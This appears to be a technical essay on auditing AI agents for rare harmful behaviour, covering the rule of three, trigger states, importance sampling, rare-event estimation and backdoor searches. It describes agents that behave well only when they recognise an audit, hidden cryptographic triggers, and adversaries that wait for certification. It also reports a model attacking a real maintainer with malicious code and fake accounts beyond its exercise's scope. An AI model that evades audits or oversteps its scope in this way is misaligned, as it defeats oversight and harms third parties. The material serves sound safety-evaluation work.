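Ranking two agents by harm can require less accuracy. If each agent's expected harm is within ε of its own proxy's, the ranking is correct whenever the proxies' expected harms differ by more than 2ε. Equal errors cancel, so two proxies that miss the same amount of harm still give the right order. A high *r*² between each proxy and its agent is not enough, because *r*² ignores constant offsets, changes of scale and reversals of sign. Choosing the best of many agents is more demanding, because the ε limit must hold for every candidate. As Ma and Zhao's result suggests, the top-ranked candidate may be the one whose proxy is most wrong.

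If a monitor uses the proxy to predict whether the agent's next action will be harmful, the proxy must be right in every state where harm is possible, though it can differ from the agent in everything else. Matching the agent's averages over episodes is not enough. Proxy B would predict every harmful payment, and Proxy A would predict none.

If a monitor instead raises an alarm whenever the agent's action differs from the proxy's, Proxy A is the better choice. With Proxy A, the monitor would raise one alarm per 100,000 requests on average, for a harmful payment. With Proxy B, it would raise about 5,000 alarms, all false, and miss the harmful payment because Proxy B would make the same payment. This kind of monitor needs a proxy that behaves well and matches the agent only where the agent also behaves well.

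To predict the effect of a new restriction, an auditor needs a proxy that matches the agent's expected harm under that restriction. If the auditor can't run the agent under it, the proxy must share the agent's reasons for whatever the restriction changes. Chlenski and colleagues advise choosing an intervention that suits the claim. Deleting sentences from a request can show which ones matter to the agent, but an auditor who wants to predict how the agent responds to a refused payment should refuse some payments.

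A proxy that matches the agent when a restriction is fully on and when it is fully off may not match it when the restriction applies only some of the time. Grimm and colleagues constructed a model that gives the right value for every deterministic policy in its environment but the wrong value for some random ones. Something similar can happen with spot checks. Suppose the agent resubmits a refused payment once, while its proxy escalates it. If a cap blocks every harmful payment, neither makes any, and if there is no cap, both make them all. But if the cap applies to a random half of submissions, the agent gets 75% of its harmful payments through and the proxy only 50%.

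## Agents that differ from the proxy only in rare states

Proxy A matches the payments agent everywhere except on special requests. A special request is an example of a *trigger state*, a state in which the agent acts differently from the proxy although the two agree almost everywhere else. If *d* is the distribution of states the auditor samples from, the *trigger probability* is

*q* = Pr[*s* is a trigger state], with *s* drawn from *d*

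In the payments example, *q* is 1 in 100,000. We now let *q* vary, but still assume that the agent does harm of 1 in every trigger state and the proxy does none.

### What the criteria report as triggers get rarer

The table uses episodes of 100 independent requests.

| Measure | *q* = 1 in 1,000 | *q* = 1 in 100,000 | *q* = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 99.9% | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
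| Total variation over an episode | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Difference in expected harm per episode | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Relative error in expected harm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest difference in harm in any one state | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agreement, total variation and the difference in expected harm all approach a perfect score as *q* shrinks, because they are averages and are meant to give little weight to rare events. The relative error and the largest difference in any one state do not change as *q* shrinks, so an auditor who tolerates no harm would prefer one of those measures.

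As with the harm-based distances, though, an auditor cannot estimate either of them from a sample without triggers. A second agent might escalate special requests to a human, exactly as Proxy A does. A log with no special requests is equally likely to come from either agent, so any calculation on that log gives the same result for both. But the largest difference from Proxy A is 1 for the original agent and 0 for the second. The largest difference in a sample is only a lower limit on the largest difference overall.

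### The rule of three

If an auditor draws *n* requests independently from *d*, and the agent and the proxy agree on all of them, the auditor can still put an upper limit on *q*.

1. The probability of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
2. The auditor rules out every *q* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest *q* that remains satisfies (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is about −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*.

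Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/*n*) for any confidence level 1 − α, and use it to plan small drug trials. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

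Much smaller limits take far more data. The next table applies the rule to a payments service that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Requests without a disagreement | 95% upper limit on *q* | Harmful payments a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To keep the expected number of harmful payments over the next *N* requests to at most one, the auditor needs about 3*N* requests on which the agent and the proxy agree.

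If *q* is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 requests has a 95% chance of containing at least one special request, and so of exposing the difference between the agent and Proxy A. The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that *q* is below the limit for this agent. That probability also depends on how plausible triggers were before the audit.

The limit is also not an estimate of *q*, because an agent without any triggers gets the same 3/*n* as one whose triggers the sample happened to miss. Drug regulators run into this problem when they use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the assigned frequency can then be higher than the true one.

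The derivation assumes that the draws are independent. Singh (2026) warns in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that correlated actions within an episode do not count as extra trials. If requests in the same episode could affect one another, 300,000 requests in episodes of 100 would provide only 3,000 independent trials. The auditor could then conclude only that at most 1 episode in 1,000 contains a disagreement. All 100 requests in such an episode might result in harmful payments, so the limit on harmful payments would be 1 in 1,000 requests instead of 1 in 100,000.

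### Choosing a smaller tolerance

An average-case criterion can limit rare harm if its tolerance ε is small enough. If the proxy does no harm, *q* is at most ε, and one harmful action does at most *M* of damage, then the agent's expected damage per request is at most ε*M*. An auditor who knows *M* and the number of requests can choose ε to keep the total expected damage acceptable.

The number of requests the auditor needs depends on *M*. Suppose a single harmful payment can cost the company $1 million, and the company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a day on its 10 million daily requests. Then ε has to be 1 in 10 billion, and the auditor needs 30 billion requests on which the proxy and the agent agree, or more than eight years of traffic.

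The auditor needs even more samples if the agent and the proxy also have ordinary disagreements that the auditor can't tell apart from harmful ones. The rule of three requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, but it applies only when the sample contains no disagreements. To show that a rate exceeds some ordinary level by no more than δ, the auditor needs a number of samples proportional to 1/δ², so a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. In Singh's example, which has a reference rate of 45%, ruling out an increase of one percentage point takes about 22,942 trials on average, and the experiment was limited to 40 trials.

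Suppose a proxy disagrees harmlessly with the payments agent on 5% of requests. With the same error rates as in the earlier example, an auditor who only counts disagreements would need over 4 billion requests to rule out harmful disagreements on an extra 1 in 100,000. Without the harmless disagreements, about 500,000 requests would be enough. The auditor can avoid most of the extra requests by examining each disagreement and counting only the harmful ones, provided that harm is recognisable when it occurs.

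A small tolerance therefore works for tasks that are frequent, cheap to run, and able to do only limited damage. It becomes impractical when one action can do very large damage, unless the auditor can find triggers faster than they appear in ordinary traffic.

### Testing a machine completely

An auditor could try to test every possible sequence of inputs instead of sampling requests. The theory of finite-state machines shows when this can work. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. The tester chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs.

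Edward Moore proved in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the tester knows nothing about how many states it has. For any experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would give different outputs in another experiment. So an auditor who has only tested a black box cannot prove that it always behaves like the proxy without assuming something about its number of states.

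If the auditor can assume a maximum size, a complete test exists. One way to build it is the W-method, which the textbook chapter *Test Generation from Finite State Models* presents. Suppose the agent has at most *k* more states than the proxy and always starts each test in the same state. The auditor then does the following:

1. Bring the agent to the point that corresponds to each of the proxy's states.
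2. From each of these points, try every sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs.
3. After each sequence, apply further inputs that would tell the proxy's states apart, to check that the agent has ended up in the right one.

If all the outputs match, the agent behaves like the proxy on every sequence of inputs, however long. The number of tests grows in proportion to *a* to the power *k* + 1, where *a* is the number of possible inputs at each step and *k* is the number of extra hidden states, so each extra hidden state multiplies the number of tests by *a*.

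A combination lock shows why the growth is unavoidable. *Basics of Logic Design* (Bletsch, 2019) uses a lock that opens after the digits 3, 8 and 4 as the standard example of a finite-state machine. Trying all 1,000 three-digit codes would open it. An agent could work the same way, accepting ten possible inputs and doing something harmful only after one particular sequence of eight. It would need eight states to track how many correct inputs it has received so far, from zero to seven. Its proxy never does the harmful thing, so it needs only one state.

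The agent has seven extra states, so the complete test consists of all 100 million sequences of eight inputs. An auditor who tries them in random order without repeating any will reach the code after about 50 million on average. An auditor who wrongly assumes at most six extra states will try all 10 million sequences of seven inputs, find no differences, and conclude that the two machines are identical. An auditor who can read the agent's table of states can find the code in eight steps.

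Complete testing suits small controllers with a known amount of memory. A language-model agent has so many possible histories that any justifiable upper bound on its number of hidden states is far too large for the method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient black-box test can find.

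### Why the trigger is rare

The trigger probability *q* is the probability that a state the auditor samples contains a trigger. How informative it is about the agent in use depends on why triggers are rare in the sampled states.

A trigger may be rare by chance, as in the payments example, where special requests come from ordinary customers who don't know their requests are special. As long as the mix of requests stays the same, *q* is the same in the audit and in use, and the rule of three gives a valid limit on harm. A moderate change in the mix weakens the limit only moderately.

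An outsider may be able to trigger the difference deliberately. Suppose the agent makes a harmful payment whenever an invoice contains a certain odd phrase. No honest supplier has ever used the phrase, so 30 million past invoices show perfect agreement with the proxy, and the auditor concludes that *q* is at most 1 in 10 million. A fraudster who discovers the phrase can then put it in 1,000 invoices a day, and the agent will pay all of them. The auditor's limit was correct for past invoices but doesn't apply to these. To guard against fraudsters, the auditor needs to know whether any trigger exists and how hard it would be to find. A worst-case criterion is appropriate here, although sampling cannot establish whether the agent meets it.

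The agent may also recognise the audit. Any state that doesn't look like a test could then be a trigger state, so *q* can be 0 in the audit and close to 1 in use. More samples from the same audit don't help, because even 300 million could fail to include a single trigger. Singh compares this to the "defeat devices" that let some cars meet emission limits during official tests and exceed them on the road. A provider who gives auditors false answers creates the same difficulty.

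This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If training rewarded caution mostly in artificial-looking situations, the agent may have learned to be more cautious in them. A proxy fitted to logs from the audit will copy that caution, so it will agree with the agent almost perfectly during the audit but hardly at all once the agent is in use.

### Replays of the July 2026 incident

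Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, show how hard it is to rule out that a model has recognized an audit. In July 2026, AISI gave several models hacking exercises on a simulated network that was connected to the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve one exercise by the permitted means. It then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

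XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found out-of-scope actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so these rates do not apply to the models that the public uses.

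During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it by replaying the incident without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each replay started just before the model submitted its code, with a summary of the run so far. They added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tool results. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

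Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, even though with only about four it already answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

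This experiment is good evidence against using a model's answers as a proxy for its actions. A direct question and a long hacking task are different states, even when both contain the same facts. The replays also show that a model's stated belief that its target is simulated does not reliably explain an attack, since Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence clearly contradicted that belief.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see how often each model would try to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

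| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
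| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

By the rule of three, Opus 5.5's result gives a 95% upper limit of 1% if its 300 runs are independent. They may not be, because each scenario was run three times, so the limit could be closer to 3%. Either limit applies only to exercises like these. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly gave up when it met obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A situation where the attack is easy could be a trigger state for it.

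The more serious doubt is that the better models may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 suggested unprompted that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model reliably acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models, which attacked much less, raised the possibility unprompted far more often and were better at identifying the purpose when asked.

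According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the lower attack rates. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the decrease to better alignment, because the later models also recognized the test more often. Either change could produce the same test scores, but only better alignment would also lower attack rates in real use. The comparison doesn't show that the later models would attack if they thought nobody was testing them, so a clean score from a model that often suspects a test is weak evidence either way.

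Recognition can also bias results in the opposite direction, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of its runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%. Astra's 32% may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real target.

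An auditor should not dismiss an attack because the model thought it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly treated real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that, in 0.76% of internal use, one of the company's models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation. At that rate, an agent that does harm only when it believes this would enter a trigger state about once in 130 cases of real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulated test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the test is simulated.

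These figures for recognition are based on what the models wrote in their reasoning or said when asked afterwards. A model might be influenced by signs of a test without mentioning them, so a low figure doesn't prove that recognition played no part.

### Adversaries that wait for the certificate

Singh's October 2026 paper shows how much harm an adversary can do by waiting until an audit is over. The adversary can be someone outside the agent who interferes with the agent's inputs, so the agent itself need not be deceptive. The adversary does nothing until the auditor issues a certificate. The auditor cannot revoke the certificate and does not inspect what happens afterwards.

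Suppose a certificate permits *H* further uses of the agent. Let *v* be the rate of harmful events while the adversary is active, *p* the rate without interference, and 1 − γ the minimum probability with which an agent free of interference must pass the audit. Singh proves that some adversary can cause, on average, at least

*H* · (*v* − *p*) · (1 − γ)

more harmful events than would otherwise occur. A stricter test cannot reduce this figure, because during the audit the adversary's inactivity makes the agent look exactly like one that nobody is interfering with. The test either passes both or fails both. Postponing the certificate doesn't reduce the figure either if the agent still passes with the same probability and is then used just as much.

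In the payments example, suppose a fraudster can make 1% of requests end in a harmful payment, and that there would be no harmful payments otherwise. If the audit passes agents free of interference 95% of the time, the expected excess is at least 95,000 harmful payments per 10 million requests after the certificate is issued. This is consistent with the rule of three, whose limit is still correct for the conditions during the audit.

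Such an adversary also worked in experiments with simulated banking tasks, where interference that began after certification caused 1.98 additional security violations for every four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). The adversary did not need to be told that the certificate had been issued. A language model that received only noisy hints about the audit put the probability that the audit had ended at 0.07 while it was still running and 0.74 afterwards. The banking agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, so the number of violations may not carry over to current agents, but the proof does not depend on the model.

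The bound no longer holds if the auditor keeps monitoring the agent after issuing the certificate and can withdraw it. Singh proves that, with a suitable monitor and permanent withdrawal, the number of harmful events above a reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses, instead of in proportion to it. In a test against an adversary that could see the monitor's rule and its current reading, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 opportunities to carry out a task. The agent also completed less work, because it could not act after the monitor withdrew its permission.

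## Searching for rare differences and estimating their probability

By the rule of three, an auditor who samples ordinary traffic needs about 3 million requests without a difference to show that the agent and the proxy differ on fewer than 1 in a million. The auditor may need far fewer if they can choose the requests.

Let *D*(*s*) be 1 if the agent and the proxy act differently in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The trigger probability *q* is the average of *D*(*s*) over the ordinary distribution of states, *d*. To search for failures instead of differences, the auditor sets *D*(*s*) to 1 wherever the agent does harm, and the mathematics stays the same. With Proxy A, both definitions pick out the special requests. With Proxy B, the auditor should count only differences that change the harm.

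### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws states from a distribution *g* in which differences are more common, then corrects for having done so. The correction takes one line of algebra:

*q* = Σₛ *d*(*s*) · *D*(*s*) = Σₛ *g*(*s*) · [*d*(*s*) / *g*(*s*)] · *D*(*s*)

The right-hand side is an average over *g*, so the auditor can estimate it from *n* draws out of *g*:

*q̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*(*sᵢ*) · *D*(*sᵢ*), where *w*(*s*) = *d*(*s*) / *g*(*s*)

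A state that *g* makes 500 times as likely gets a weight of 1/500. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it averages to *q* over many repetitions, as long as *g* can draw every trigger state that can occur under *d*. The ideal *g* would draw only trigger states, in proportion to their probability under *d*. Every weight would then equal *q*, so a single draw would give the exact answer, but constructing this *g* requires already knowing *q* and all the triggers.

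Suppose the auditor of the payments agent suspects that the special requests are urgent requests from new suppliers, a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 requests. The auditor draws half the sample from this group and half from all other requests. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 inside the group and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 outside it. If the group contains all the special requests, 1% of the group is special. A sample of 10,000 requests will then contain about 50 special ones, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Finding 50 special requests in ordinary traffic would take about 5 million requests.

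Now suppose that only a tenth of the special requests are in the group. About 96% of samples will contain no special request from outside it, and in those samples the estimate averages 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value. In most of the others, a single special request with a weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 20 times the true value. The average over all samples is still correct, but an auditor draws only one sample, and its estimate will most likely be too low. The auditor can't detect the problem from that sample, because the few special requests in it all have the same small weight.

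### Learning where to look from weaker agents

An auditor who doesn't already suspect where an agent fails can try to learn this from data. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this for two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, so its own failures were too few to learn from.

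The researchers used the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which the training process had already recorded. They trained a network *f*(*x*) to predict the probability of failure from a starting condition *x*, such as the shape of the track, and from how far training had progressed. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.

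To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with *g*(*x*) proportional to *d*(*x*) · √*f*(*x*). The square root is there because chance also affects whether an episode fails. The variance of the estimate therefore depends on Σₓ *d*(*x*)² *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*), which this choice of *g* minimizes. Doubling every prediction would change neither the search nor the estimate, so *f* only has to be accurate about the relative danger of different conditions.

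| Median number of episodes | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided by *f* | 5 | 33 |

Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% reliability, took 750 guided episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The gain is smaller than for finding a failure because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so they could not be ranked against each other. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

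To use this method, an auditor must be able to set the starting conditions and must have records of how earlier versions of the agent failed. Developers have such records, but outside auditors seldom do. An auditor would train *f* on the states where earlier versions differed from the proxy to look for disagreement between the proxy and the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues did not try this, and it may work less well, because an early version will differ from the proxy in many states where the finished agent does not.

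### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a similar problem for text. A small language model reads a random input and always outputs its most probable next token, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular rare token. Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each token appeared, then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could make only 65,536 calls to the model.

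They compared two approaches. Importance sampling uses gradients, which measure how each input token affects the output, to search for inputs that produce the target token. *Activation extrapolation* instead records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts of different samples, which turns *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent.

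Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling. Both need the model's internals, and importance sampling also fails whenever triggering inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can easily estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. For the same reason, a search would fail on an agent with a cryptographically hidden trigger.

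They also suggest a way to audit a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The auditor defines a distribution broad enough to give every situation the model could meet in use at least a tiny probability, then estimates the probability of catastrophe under that distribution. The auditor must define catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident. This approach needs estimators that work at extremely small probabilities, and the 2024 methods handled only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another.

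### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

A sample of queries that produces no failures can still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each query comes by its *elicitation probability* *p*, the probability that a random reply to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the sample to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to predict the highest *p* in a much larger set of queries.

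The line implies that −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. For instance, if the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%, the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then about 5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

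This method needs either the model's output probabilities or many repeated replies to each query, which an auditor can collect through an ordinary API. It assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. It relies on ten data points, so it is sensitive to which queries the sample includes. The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

An auditor could forecast disagreement by replacing *p* with the total variation distance between the agent's and the proxy's action probabilities in each state. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would certainly fail for the payments agent, because forecasting requires the distance to increase gradually towards the rare cases. For that agent, the distance is 0 for every ordinary request and 1 for every special one, so the ten largest values in a sample without special requests would all be 0.

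### Rare events inside the network

Activation extrapolation improved in July 2026, when Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied *multilevel splitting* to the same benchmark. Their method replaces one rare event with a series of commoner ones:

1. Draw many activations from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones, and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
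2. Keep those above a threshold and record what fraction they are.
3. Copy the survivors and move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token is the top choice, then multiply the fractions.

Six rounds that each keep a tenth of the activations would give an estimate of 1 in a million.

The new method was less biased than recombining parts of activations, which tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Overestimates are useful to an auditor who worries more about wrongly clearing an agent than about raising a false alarm, and recombining activations did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. It had looked better in 2024, probably because Wu and Hilton used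 known probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which removed the zeros. An auditor can't make this adjustment because the true probabilities are unknown.

Parulekar and Liu present their method as a diagnostic, not a certification. It needs the model's activations, and they tested it only on models with one to four layers. It fails if the fitted distribution has the wrong shape far from the average, which caused some severe underestimates. It can also count activations that no input would produce. This makes it hard to use for estimating how often a proxy and an agent disagree, since a proxy that takes text as input gives no output for an activation that corresponds to no text.

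### Using an altered model as the proposal

Wu and Hilton's and Parulekar and Liu's methods treat the model as deterministic and vary its input. An agent that acts partly at random may also do harm on a request it has handled safely a thousand times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it instead generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

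To estimate the probability of a harmful reply more efficiently, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The results matched those of brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

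The unsafe version is a proxy here, but it does not have to be faithful, because the weights correct for differences between it and the original. A poor match makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The same method would work for whole trajectories, because the environment's probabilities are the same for both models and cancel in the weights. But the auditor needs to know how likely the agent would have been to take each of the proxy's actions, and the proxy must be able to do every harmful thing that the agent can do. Proxy A never makes a harmful payment, so it would be useless for this purpose.

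In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the unsafe version, adjusting the model's weights to make the event more common. They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a reply. For probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The models were small (120 million and 2.6 billion parameters). To use the method, an auditor also needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event.

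Training can also make the unsafe version take the easiest routes to the event more often and other routes less often. The observed weights then look stable even though the estimate misses much of the risk, as in the payments example. Yang and colleagues say that observed weights cannot be used to prove that the sample covers routes nobody has seen.

Splitting can work without an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of partly written replies at intervals and group them by how likely they seem to lead to the event. They copy replies in small, promising groups, remove some from crowded groups, and share each group's total weight among its members. The estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is bad, though bad grouping wastes effort. The auditor can also reuse the replies to estimate the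 probability of a harm that nobody had listed at the start. For an agent, this method would require saving and restoring the whole environment at each pause, which is possible in a simulator but not with real payments.

### Do weaker versions share an agent's rare failures?

The driving and humanoid results suggest that they often do. The guided estimates approached the true failure rates faster than they would have if *f* had missed a large share of the failures. But both tasks were physical control, where a less skilled agent makes more of the same mistakes. A simpler method in the same experiments replayed every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those conditions but still failed in others.

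I expect weaker versions of an agent to share its failures that come from clumsiness but not those that require skill. In the simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into practical obstacles, so its record would be a poor guide to what a more capable successor might do. A harmful habit may also appear only late in training. If the payments agent learned to pay special requests in its final week of training, its earlier versions would have escalated them, and a predictor trained on those versions could steer the tests away from those requests.

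Unsafe versions made from the finished agent avoid the problem of late training, but their coverage is also uncertain. When Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with brute-force sampling, they left out requests for which 10,000 replies contained no harm, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the rarest cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the random result if it includes several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, but it does not help when failures are too rare for random tests to find.

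### Counterexample-guided search

Some searches aim at disagreement from the start. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built a proxy for a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal list of numbers after each. Their networks accepted or rejected strings of symbols. The proxy was a finite automaton that did the same. The method works as follows:

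1. Ask the network to classify various strings, and build the smallest automaton that fits its answers. This is the proxy.
2. Build a second, rougher automaton by sorting the network's internal states into clusters, starting with a single cluster.
3. Explore both automata in parallel until they disagree about a string.
4. Run the network on that string. If the proxy was wrong, the string is a counterexample, and the proxy must be rebuilt to fit it. If the second automaton was wrong, split one of its clusters.
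5. Repeat until the two automata agree or time runs out.

Comparing two automata is much easier than comparing an automaton with a network, and the auditor can then test the network on the strings where the two automata disagree. Every counterexample is genuine because it has been checked against the network itself. The search easily found misclassified strings even for some networks that had classified all their training and test data correctly.

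Agreement between the automata does not prove that either matches the network, since both may be wrong in the same way. The method also needs access to the network's internal states, and for some networks the automaton grew to more than 30,000 states before the researchers stopped it. Applying the method to a language-model agent would be far harder, but auditors can still follow the general procedure of building two different proxies, looking for situations where they disagree, and running the agent only on those. This procedure will miss any trigger that both proxies lack.

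### Searching for hidden triggers by planning

In a game, someone who tampers with an agent's training can plant a trigger that is a long sequence of an opponent's moves. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats finding such a sequence as a planning problem. Its program plays the opponent and uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible move sequences and runs more simulated games on the branches that have gone worst for the agent so far. The program then replays the most suspicious sequences to check whether they reliably make the agent fail.

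The program detected over 99% of triggers in a contest between simulated humanoids. In a simulated wireless network with well-hidden triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points. The program needs a simulator in which to play against the agent, but no access to the agent's internals.

Chen and colleagues count a sequence as a trigger if the agent earns a low reward after it. This suits a game where the planted behaviour is losing, but it would miss a trigger that makes the agent do something harmful that its reward ignores or even favours. An auditor with a proxy could instead search for sequences after which the agent and the proxy act differently. Either way, tree search depends on early signs of success, so it would help little with an agent that works like the eight-digit combination lock, where the first seven correct inputs have no visible effect.

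### Finding one difference and finding none

A single confirmed difference, however the auditor found it, refutes the claim that the agent and the proxy always act alike. It does not refute a claim that they differ on at most 1 request in 100,000, because a search may find a case that would never occur in use. To test that claim, the auditor needs to estimate how often differences occur in use. Importance sampling provides this estimate, unlike a search alone.

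Finding no difference is much harder to interpret than finding one. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has a trigger. If the search would find an existing trigger 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. An auditor can estimate the success rate by planting triggers in copies of the agent and counting how many the search finds, but planted triggers may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

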